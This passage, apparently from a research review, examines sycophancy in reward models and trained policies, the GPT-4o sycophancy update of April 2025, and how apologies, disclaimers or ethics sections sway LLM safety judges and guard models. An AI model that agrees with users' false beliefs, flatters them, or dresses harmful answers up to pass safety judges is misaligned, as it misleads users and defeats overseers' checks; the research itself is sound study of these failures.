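| Reward model | Agreed with wrong users, on questions the model gets right unaided | Agreed with right users, on questions the model gets wrong unaided |
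|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |

Nulling reduced harmful agreement by 2 to 11 points and helpful agreement by 13 to 54. On maths problems, it raised the rate at which the AllenAI model sided with mistaken users from 76% to 89%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the reward model's activations mix agreement with useful signals, so a linear edit can't remove the agreement and keep the rest.

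Some loss of helpful agreement was unavoidable, though. Suppose agreeing with the user adds 1.5 to an answer's reward. On one question, the correct answer leads by 1.0 without a suggestion, so a wrong suggestion puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.5, and removing the bonus restores the correct answer's lead. On another question, the wrong answer leads by 1.0 without a suggestion. A right suggestion puts the correct answer ahead by 0.5, and removing the bonus puts the wrong answer ahead again. A reward model unaffected by users' suggestions would score zero in both columns. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often users have information that the reward model lacks, such as a detail about their own work.

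The more serious failure is that the values in the first column didn't drop close to zero, as they should have. The AllenAI model's results also suggest that nulling disturbed its grading in another way. After nulling, it agreed with 89% of wrong suggestions on maths problems but only 28% of right ones. The two figures come from different questions, but a model that simply kept rewarding agreement should have agreed often on both. The RewardBench 2 results don't cover nulling the sycophancy direction, so they can't show how much damage that did.

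In a separate test, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the final activations, just before the reward head, to distinguish agreement with a user who is wrong from agreement with one who is right. The classifiers' AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, while equivalent classifiers for long and short answers scored between 0.84 and 1.00. If the two kinds of agreement look nearly the same in these activations, no linear edit to them can lower the reward for one without lowering it for the other.

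That test may understate what the activations contain. Each classifier classified single answers from many different questions, while a reward model only has to rank answers to the same question. A small difference between correct and incorrect agreement might be detectable when comparing answers to one question but not across thousands of questions. Skywork-Qwen-8B, the least sycophantic of the five models, also had the highest AUC.

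### Subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had more success with a linear method. They trained a probe on a reward model's activations to distinguish sycophantic answers from others, then subtracted its score S from the reward R:

R_new = R − λS

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. It was chosen so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across different answers to the same request.

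They tested the penalty on feedback about 300 poems. The language model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback on each poem, and the reward model UltraRM chose the one with the highest score. Depending on the condition, the user said they really liked the poem, said they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 then judged how often each stated opinion led to more positive feedback than no opinion. The difference between the two rates is the positivity gap, which is zero if the user's opinion has no effect on tone.

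As UltraRM chose from more candidates, the sycophancy gap widened with the original reward but narrowed with the penalty.

The two methods are closely related, though this result seems to contradict the nulling result. If a linear probe takes the same final activation h as the reward head, its score is S = u·h plus a constant. Subtracting λS from the reward then replaces the head's weights w with w − λu. Nulling a unit direction p replaces them with w − (w·p)p. Nulling is therefore a penalty whose size depends on how much the head already rewards the feature, whereas with an explicit penalty the developer can make λ as large as they like.

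Suppose u has length 1 and w·u is 0.3. A λ of 0.3 makes the head indifferent to the feature, as nulling would. A λ of 0.5 makes each unit of the feature cost 0.2, so the reward model now prefers answers that lack it. Papadatos and Freedman may have succeeded partly because their penalty went past indifference. (The match isn't exact, because for open-ended answers their probe used activations averaged over the whole answer.)

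The experiments also measured different outcomes. A poem has no correct answer, and the poem experiment didn't test agreement with users who were right, so a penalty that made UltraRM reject all agreement could pass the poem test and fail badly on factual questions. Nulling might also have reduced the positivity gap if Fein and colleagues had tried it on poems. The results are compatible if linear methods can reduce how far feedback follows the user's taste but can't separate deserved from undeserved agreement.

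### Editing neurons and reading features

Other researchers intervene earlier in the reward model. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) identifies neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five features: length, number of paragraphs, overlap with the user's wording, exclamation marks and bold text. The method holds these neurons at their median values while the reward model scores an answer. Their activity is then the same for every answer, so they can't contribute to a difference in reward.

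The method changes fewer than 2% of a model's neurons and hardly ever makes grading worse, but it improved benchmark scores only slightly. For the reward model FsfairX, overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.7% to 86.8%. A simple length penalty raised it to 89.7% but lowered accuracy on pairs where the better answer was longer. The intervention on FsfairX may have been too weak, because Shinoda and colleagues changed only about 1,900 of its 2.2 million neurons, compared with 21,000 in GRM, a smaller reward model.

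Of the five features, exclamation marks are the closest to a cheerful tone. On pairs where the better answer had fewer of them, FsfairX's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.2%. Those percentages would fit a set of 97 pairs, which would make the gain one pair. The length penalty raised accuracy on the same pairs to 77.3%, which suggests that much of the apparent bias toward exclamation marks was a bias toward long answers.

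The edited reward models produced better training data. When the researchers trained a Llama model with DPO on answers labeled by GRM, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-Turbo was 37.5%. With labels from the edited GRM, it was 41.9%, slightly above the 40.6% achieved with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The study didn't cover sycophancy, which would be harder to remove this way because agreement is not as easy to count as exclamation marks.

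A different approach is to build a reward model whose parts people can inspect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, used a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large set, ideally with one meaning each. In their model, only about 0.3% of the features can be active at once. The reward is

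r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

where each z is how active a feature is and each w is its learned weight. GPT-4o described the features after reading text that activated them.

| Feature | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.0 |
| General advice | +7.6 |
| Ethical considerations | +7.1 |
| Guidance and support | +3.6 |
| Derogatory and offensive text | −8.3 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −8.8 |

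The "guidance and support" feature covers encouragement and activates on text such as "Take care!" Its weight is positive, as a valence account would predict, but less than half that of the feature for calculations. If these examples are typical, warmth is one modest contribution among many, which fits the one-input hypothesis. However, these few features were chosen for illustration, and a feature's effect on the reward depends on its activation as well as its weight.

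The descriptions are also loose. One example for "ethical considerations" is an ordinary sign-off inviting further questions. The model computes its reward from the last token alone, so some of these features may respond to how an answer ends.

Zhang and colleagues changed the weight of one safety-related feature. Rewards for good answers to safety questions rose, and other rewards stayed nearly the same. They could use the same method to test whether the guidance and support feature causes sycophancy, by setting its weight to zero and repeating the experiment with mistaken users. If the reward model favored answers that agreed with those users as often as before, that feature wouldn't be the cause.

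### Warmth, praise and agreement

People use "sycophancy" to mean warmth towards the user, praise for the user's work or agreement with the user's claim, and an answer can show any of these without the others. Suppose a user claims that a bridge they designed will hold. "Thank you for sharing this, but the bridge will fail" is warm, "Your drawings are superb, but the bridge will fail" praises the work, and "Yes, it will hold" only agrees. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, warns that an evaluator that scores surface agreement may confuse politeness with accepting a false premise.

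The factual test isolates agreement. Both replies used for the sycophancy direction had the form "The answer is" followed by an option, so neither was warmer or more flattering. If the scored answers were equally plain, positive wording can't explain why reward models scored the mistaken user's answer higher on 24% to 63% of questions.

In the poem experiment, the positivity gap grew because UltraRM scored feedback higher when it matched the user's opinion, which meant more negative feedback for a user who disliked the poem. Although this experiment involves tone, a general bias toward positive text doesn't explain the result either. With that bias, UltraRM would select warmer feedback in all three conditions, and the gap would have no particular reason to grow.

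Models that answer questions show a similar separation. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied two small models that often abandoned correct answers when the user expressed doubt. Steering made them do this less. In Llama 3.2, it reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong from 52% to 25%, while steering in a random direction reduced it to 43%. In some examples, the other model, Gemma 3, still apologised after steering and told the user they were right to question it, but then gave the correct answer.

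Models also defer to sources other than the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave models questions in which the user backed one wrong answer and an outside source backed another. The models adopted the outside source's answer more often than the user's. Giving too much weight to any claim in the prompt would explain this result, but a tendency to please the user would not.

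A weaker valence account is still possible. Agreement might activate a general signal for "good" inside a reward model even when the wording is neutral, much as the emotion vectors in Claude responded to a dangerous dose described in cheerful words. Positive emotion vectors also increased Claude's agreement with false statements, so valence and agreement are somewhat related in models that write answers. To test this in a reward model, researchers could write eight replies to each question, covering every combination of warm or cold tone, agreement or disagreement, and right or wrong answer. If the reward head does not distinguish warmth from agreement, nulling a valence direction should reduce the bonuses for both.

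### Do agreement and truth share directions?

Ideally, a reward model would stop rewarding agreement with false claims but keep rewarding agreement with true ones. That requires an internal signal for whether the claim is true, separate from the signal for what the user thinks. Several researchers have looked for such signals in attention heads, the components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. All the models they studied answered questions rather than scoring answers.

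Their conclusions seem to conflict at first. Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy direction with a truthfulness direction and found that the two had little in common. Their average cosine similarity was −0.22, and they shared only 32% of their most informative heads. Steering towards truthfulness made answers more accurate but didn't stop the model from giving in when the user doubted its answer.

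*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found a large overlap instead. In twelve models, 40% to 87% of the heads most involved in sycophancy were also among those most involved in separating true statements from false ones. The directions these heads wrote for the two tasks had cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81.

The two studies define sycophancy differently. Genadi and colleagues contrast replies that give in to the user with replies that hold firm, so their direction represents the model's behavior. Pandey contrasts prompts where the user states a wrong opinion with prompts where the opinion is right, so that direction partly represents whether the user's claim is true and, by construction, overlaps somewhat with a truth direction.

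Pandey's interventions are more informative than the overlap. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, but accuracy in judging isolated statements stayed at about 70%. The heads seem to carry a signal that the user is wrong, which the model needs to avoid agreeing with the user but not to judge a statement on its own. If so, sycophancy occurs when the model fails to act on this signal, at least in these models.

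When the user's claim was an opinion with no factual answer, the model used many of the same heads, but their output pointed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual claims (cosine below 0.14). This is another reason not to expect a correction that works on poems to work on factual questions.

Pandey also compared the sycophancy heads with the heads for an unrelated sentiment task. They overlapped 4 to 7 times as much as chance would predict, compared with 12 to 25 times for tasks about correctness. This is only weak evidence against sycophancy being mainly a valence effect, because the sycophancy prompts differed in truth but not in tone.

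The user's opinion itself seems to affect the model through another mechanism. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong option. They copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, this began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. The model didn't retrieve its own answer until layer 17.

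A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried information about which option the user had named, but little about which option was correct. Switching them off removed most of the sycophancy and reduced accuracy only slightly. The same heads mattered when the user described the answer without naming it, but a vague challenge such as "Are you sure?" involved different heads. If sycophancy came from a single signal for pleasing the user, it would not obviously involve different heads in these cases.

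If reward models work similarly, they may represent the user's opinion and the truth separately in the middle layers, then mix them before the reward head. That would explain why nulling the last activation failed, and it suggests switching off opinion heads in a reward model instead. The reward model would still stop benefiting from correct suggestions on questions it can't answer, because these heads carry the user's opinion whether it is right or wrong.

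Retraining might avoid that loss, since it can change how a model combines the two signals. Pandey used DPO to train two models against sycophancy. The sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Probes for sycophancy still detected false statements about as well as before, so the training had left the warning signal in place. To work on a reward model, the same training would need preference data that includes both users who are right and users who are wrong. Otherwise, the reward model could learn to reward contradicting users even when they are right.

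## What happens when a policy is trained on a valence-biased reward?

A reward model that slightly overrates warm answers can still rank most pairs correctly. Training a policy on its scores is riskier, because a small but consistent bonus for warmth could lead a policy that gives warm and plain answers equally often to give warm ones nearly every time.

The mathematics is the same for any bias, but most of the experiments concern agreement or length, so conclusions about valence are partly inference.

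### How training magnifies a small bias

If a policy pursued reward without limit, it could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the trained policy, π₀ is the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ.

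Suppose there are two equally good answers, which the starting model gives equally often. The warmer one has a reward of 0.4 and the plainer one has 0. If the trained policy gives the warmer answer with probability p, the quantity to maximise is

0.4p − β[p ln(p/0.5) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.5)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.4/β

With β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 4. The odds are then e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1, so the best policy gives the warmer answer about 98% of the time. For any number of answers, the same reasoning gives

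π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.4 means that annotators prefer the warmer answer about 60% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy would also give that answer about 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would give it about 98% of the time, even though annotators only mildly prefer it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant, so the value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

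Even smaller biases can matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators under emotional strain may prefer answers that validate the user. If strained annotators supply 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, the share of labels favoring that answer rises from 50% to 53%. That corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12, and with β = 0.1 the policy would give the validating answer 77% of the time. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't help, because errors in the same direction don't average out. The paper has no data on whether strained annotators have this preference.

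A bias has the most influence when answers would otherwise score about the same. If the plainer answer in the first example earned an extra 0.6 for accuracy, it would lead by 0.2, and the policy would give the warmer answer 12% of the time. If the plainer answer earned an extra 0.3, the warmer one would still lead by 0.1 and appear 73% of the time.

The effect of training also depends on how often the starting model gives the warmer answer. If it did so 1% of the time, training with a gap of 0.4 would raise this to about 36%, and an answer it never gave would stay at zero. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, ran into this limit when they used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to write with a requested valence between −1 and 1. In each training pair, the preferred answer was the one whose measured valence was closer to the request. When asked for a valence of 1,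 the trained model reached only about 0.19. The starting model had rarely produced strongly emotional candidate answers, so few of the preferred answers were extreme. More extreme targets and a larger, more varied set of candidates raised the result to about 0.38.

This limit offers little protection against ordinary warmth, which chatbots already produce often.

### Choosing the best of several answers

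A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy, through best-of-N selection, which means drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 50% chance of being warm and every warm answer outscores every plain one, the chance of selecting a warm answer is 1 − 0.5ᴺ, or 94% with four answers and 98% with six. Only the ranking matters, so a warmth bonus of 0.001 would have the same effect as a bonus of 0.4 if both produced the same ranking.

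Real drafts also differ in ways other than warmth. If the rest of the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and warmth adds 0.4, I calculate that best-of-16 would choose a warm answer about 67% of the time and best-of-256 about 76%.

The formula for the best policy still gives 98% in this case when β = 0.1. But that policy would also have to raise the rest of the reward by ten standard deviations, and a real training run is unlikely to find answers that good. Training moves towards the 98% limit but may stop well short of it.

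### When does agreement grow?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies this mathematics to users who state a false belief. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Let mA be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers, and mC the average over its correcting ones. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the quantity here.) Training changes the probability of agreement by

p(1 − p)(mA − mC) / Z

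Agreement therefore grows exactly when mA is greater than mC. If the starting model nearly always corrects the user, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so training changes its behavior little.

When the penalty is strong, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers have a higher average reward, but when it is weak, a few high-scoring answers can decide the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99% of correcting answers score 0 and the other 1% score 3. The average reward is then 1 for agreeing answers and 0.03 for correcting ones, and with β = 1 agreement grows. With β = 0.1, the rare high-scoring corrections dominate mC and agreement shrinks. Someone who audited this reward model by comparing average scores could therefore predict the wrong direction.

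The paper also works out how annotators' bias enters the reward. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, there are log odds that annotators prefer the agreeing one. If the reward model fits the preferences perfectly, the average of these log odds over all pairs equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

Corrections can earn a higher mean reward even when annotators choose agreement most of the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat the correction with probability 0.6, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log odds of winning are about −0.1, so the mean reward is higher for corrections.

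Annotators might favour agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Only the first has much to do with pleasantness. If the second explains the bias, it should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but the paper doesn't test this.

The researchers tested how often three public reward models favour agreement. They used prompts in which a user suggested an answer or challenged the model's, and generated 128 answers to each. They instructed the model to support the user in half of the answers and to put accuracy first in the other half. The agreeing answers received the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

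That gap predicted whether optimisation would increase sycophancy. As N increased, best-of-N selection chose sycophantic answers more often on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the other prompts. The policy was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

Valence could explain some of the gap, because the two sets of answers differed in style and the reward models may have preferred the more encouraging one. In one example, a user suggests that muscle turns into fat without exercise. The sycophantic answer starts by reassuring the user they are basically right, while the other starts with "Actually" and a correction. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't control for length or the strength of sentiment.

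The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from agreeing answers when the user's belief is false:

λ = β ln(mA/mC), or zero if mA is not greater than mC

In the two-answer example, with the warmer answer treated as the agreeing one, this gives 0.1 × ln(e⁴) = 0.4, which exactly cancels the bias. The paper proves that this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible while keeping agreement from rising above its starting level. It doesn't reduce agreement below that level, so a model that endorsed 30% of false beliefs before training would still endorse 30% afterwards.

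The researchers derived this correction but didn't test it, although Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty has a similar form. The correction requires a detector for agreement and a way to tell which beliefs are false. A policy trained against an unreliable detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

### What happened in training runs

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained two small policies on a reward model before and after editing its reward head. The edits reduced the reward model's sensitivity to features chosen from a list that includes length, confidence, sycophancy and emoji. Claude Sonnet 5 then scored the policies' answers for sycophancy.

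| Policy | Before training | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the edited reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Both policies became more sycophantic under the original reward and less so under the edited one. Judged quality was no lower under the edited reward than under the original. The changes are small, and Liu and colleagues combined several edits, so the results don't show which one reduced sycophancy. Emoji are the only item on the list close to cheerful tone.

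Correcting one bias can also create another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama policy with a penalty on length. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. A penalty on warmth could similarly push a policy towards agreement or overconfidence.

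Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere. The nulling experiments on reward models used fixed sets, so they don't show what a policy trained on the corrected rewards would learn. To find out, developers have to train a policy or run best-of-N selection, then measure several biases in the answers it produces.

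### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a sycophantic policy is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, then began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

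OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can make a policy favor agreeable answers over accurate ones. Suppose the primary signal puts an accurate answer ahead by 0.5, while user ratings put an agreeable one ahead by 1.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the accurate answer leads by 0.3. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the agreeable answer leads by 0.1. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the share of agreeable answers rises from about 5% to 73%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real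 weights.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and released the update anyway. The user trial could hardly serve as an independent check, because it partly measured the same approval that the new reward signal encouraged.

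A reward for siding with the user would explain the behaviour OpenAI described better than a reward for positive valence. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. A reward for pleasant text should have led it to soothe an angry user instead.

Valence may still have mattered in the users, who may enjoy having someone share their anger and press thumbs-up for that reason. OpenAI published no measurements of its reward models' internal states, and its account of the cause is an early assessment of several simultaneous changes. So the case shows how user approval can plausibly make a policy more sycophantic, but it can't show that a valence direction in the evaluator was responsible.

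### A reward that people can read

If OpenAI's reward had consisted of separate, labelled parts, someone might have noticed the problem before training. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built such a reward in *From Constitutions to Control*. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, into 329 scored items. The experiments used 89 of these items, and the reward was a weighted sum of an answer's scores on them.

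Three judge models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, each ranked candidate answers with the full constitution in the prompt, and the researchers fitted weights to predict each model's rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight for sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Giving a judge written principles evidently doesn't guarantee that its rankings will follow them. However, the sycophancy weight was fitted alongside 88 others, so it may partly reflect items that tend to occur with sycophancy.

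A preference for kind words doesn't easily explain Gemma's positive weight, because the revised sycophancy item also counts unkind answers, such as a harsh review written to please a user who dislikes a poem. The researchers' first version of the item checked for praise, but praise can be deserved. In the revised version, a grader compares the answer with a new answer to the same request with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance of the judgement has changed.

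Because the weight was visible, Gaebler and colleagues could change it. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for sycophancy and for "performative independence", which means moving away from the user's opinion just to seem independent. For each request, they then used the reward to choose one of five candidate reviews, written to justify ratings from 1 to 5, and fine-tuned the policy on the chosen reviews.

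In the test, each policy rated the same text for a user who liked it and for a user who disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. Training used poems and maths solutions, but the improvement carried over to written arguments. Some difference remained even under the strongest penalty, partly because the sycophancy scores contained errors.

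The researchers also refitted the reward so that desirable behaviours could have only zero or positive weights, and undesirable ones only zero or negative weights. Training on this version gave similar results. The constraint prevents the reward from encouraging sycophancy, whatever the judge's rankings, but it may leave sycophancy's weight at zero, so unlike the explicit penalty, it doesn't ensure that the reward discourages sycophancy.

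Sign constraints would be harder to apply to warmth than to sycophancy, which is always undesirable as the researchers define it. Warmth suits a message to someone who is grieving but adds little to a proof, so a single weight with a fixed sign can't represent its value in both cases.

Leaving warmth out of the rubric might work better. In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues changed preference labels to favour job recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up much of the bias, while those trained with rubric-based rewards changed little, because no rubric item recorded which gender a recommendation favoured. A rubric with no item for cheerful tone might similarly resist a warmth bias, unless another item, such as care for the user's situation, rewarded warmth indirectly.

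All these policies learned from answers chosen from a fixed set. In reinforcement learning, a policy can search for new answers that exploit scoring errors, so the corrections might work less well there.

### Warmer wording or different internal signals?

A policy trained on a warmth-biased reward will probably write more warmly, but that alone doesn't show that its internal valence has changed. It may have learned to open with "Great question!" while assessing the user's work as before. Kim and Khalid measured only the valence of the text their model wrote, and Liu et al. and Gaebler et al. also judged their policies by the answers the policies gave.

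Preference training can change a policy's internal signals, or their influence on its behaviour, as well as its wording. Berg and Kaiser found that DPO strengthened the effect of valence on a model's choices while leaving the valence direction almost unchanged. Jiang and colleagues found that DPO raised readings of a confidence signal when a preferred word appeared in the model's own reply. Neither experiment used a reward with a known warmth bias.

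The difference affects what a developer should monitor. A sentiment classifier could detect warmer wording, and an instruction to write plainly might remove it. Neither would help much if training had made the policy more confident in its first attempt, because it might then skip checking a calculation and report the wrong result in neutral language.

Researchers could separate these effects by running the same finished conversations through the policy before and after training, comparing the valence and confidence readings, and then steering both versions by the same amount. If the readings match but steering changes the trained version's choices more, training has strengthened the influence of valence without changing how the model represents the text. If the readings and the effects of steering both match, and only the policy's new answers are warmer, it has probably just learned a style.

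## Can automated evaluators be trusted to judge safety?

Developers can test a model for harmful behaviour before releasing it, but they often rely on LLM judges to do so. A safety judge takes a request and an answer and classifies the answer as harmful or harmless. The published figures for how often a model helps with dangerous requests come from these classifications, so a judge influenced by an answer's tone could make an unsafe model look safe.

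In experiments, adding one sentence changed some judges' safety verdicts. Sentences that apologised or made a claim about the answer had the largest effects, while friendly wording had little effect.

### When tone and safety disagree

An answer's tone is a poor guide to its safety. An accurate warning has to name the danger, such as a poison or an overdose, a refusal often begins with an apology, and a model may give dangerous help cheerfully. These invented answers about smoking show the four combinations of positive or negative tone with safe or unsafe content.

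| | Safe content | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant wording | "Well done for quitting! Your body is already recovering." | "Smoking is a joy, so ignore the scaremongers." |
| Unpleasant wording | "Smoking causes lung cancer, and many smokers die of it." | "You're too weak to quit, so don't bother trying." |

A judge driven by valence would approve both pleasant answers and reject both unpleasant ones. It would wrongly approve the cheerful endorsement of smoking and wrongly reject the cancer warning, but it would get the other two right. On a test set where tone and safety agree 80% of the time, it would score 80% without recognising harm.

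Both kinds of error occur in practice, though tone may not be the cause. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, includes a request to translate a French sentence that praises smoking and dismisses its dangers. The reference label for the translation is "unsafe". The safety model MD-Judge also labeled it unsafe, but another, YuFeng-XGuard, labeled it safe. The safe label might be due to the sentence's pleasant wording, or to the reasonable distinction between translating a sentence and endorsing it.

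In the control condition of *Context Over Content*, where the prompt didn't mention any stakes, the three judges marked 9% to 14% of the safe answers to HarmBench requests as unsafe, but at most 1.3% of the refusals. Negative content in the safe answers might explain the difference (one warned that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas), but so might their level of detail, since a refusal contains almost nothing a judge could object to. A language model wrote the safe answers, and some may actually have been unsafe.

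### Adding an apology to a harmful answer

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how surface features of answers affect 11 judges from five model families. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. Various models responded to them, producing 2,303 pairs of answers. The researchers then altered the answers, for example by adding an apology at the start or a friendly offer of more help at the end.

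In the first test, each judge compared an answer with an altered copy of itself and could declare a tie, which was the right verdict. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. In the second test, the researchers altered all the answers from one of two competing models and measured the change in that model's win rate, in percentage points.

| Judge | Apology: same answer | Apology: competing models | Friendly ending: same answer | Friendly ending: competing models |
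|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −17 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

When two answers were identical except for an apology, GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic one safer. The effect was smaller when the answers came from different models, because the judge had real differences to consider. Still, a 15-point shift could raise a model's win rate from 50% to 65%.

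Valence doesn't explain this pattern well. "Sorry" is a negative word, so a judge that equated pleasant with safe should have preferred the friendly ending to the apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that judges associate apologies with safety because models usually apologise when they refuse unsafe requests. The added sentence also said that the chatbot could not respond, so judges may have mistaken the answer for a partial refusal, an error about content as well as tone.

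The judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs, but those with higher agreement were not consistently less sensitive to the alterations. If most of the safe answers in a dataset contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels by looking for apologies.

### Newer judges and guard models

The judges in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including two guard models, which developers use to filter unsafe content. They took 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals from a public benchmark and added fixed sentences before or after each, leaving the original text unchanged. Some additions, such as a disclaimer or a moral reflection, only commented on the answer. Others, such as a token refusal before the harmful text, also made a new claim.

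The comments changed 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of those of the guard model Llama Guard 4. The rate was at most 0.6% for every other language model. Sentences that made a claim had about three times as much effect on the two vulnerable judges, and the worst one changed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". The same sentence changed only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts. No sentence had a detectable effect on the other guard model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

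Two of the comments come close to testing the unpleasant row of the smoking table. When a closing remark said the information was dangerous, Llama Guard 4 caught 16 harmful answers it had previously missed, which is what we would expect from a judge that equated negative content with harm. But negative wording alone rarely made a safe answer look dangerous. Adding a grim lecture about violence to a refusal changed at most 2.3% of any judge's correct verdicts to "unsafe".

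None of the added comments was cheerful, so the study doesn't show whether a warm tone would hide harm. Its judges were also mostly small or mid-priced models.

Older specialised judges have shown larger style effects. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four open-weight safety judges, including Llama Guard 3, on restyled answers. Zhang (2026) reports in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* that small style changes raised the share of harmful answers a judge classified as safe by up to 24 percentage points.

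Sounding responsible can also help a harmful answer pass. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a model that answered a Telugu request about faking a spokesperson's appearance in an advertisement. The model gave a step-by-step procedure and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the answer, citing the ethics section.

### Do a reward model's safety features track harm?

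Looking inside a reward model might show whether it recognises harm or only unpleasant language. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the models' activations into 16,384 features. For each feature, they compared its total activity h⁺ in the preferred answers with its total activity h⁻ in the rejected ones:

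s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

C, the average total activity per feature, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o read text that activated the highest-scoring features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 32 features rated 5.

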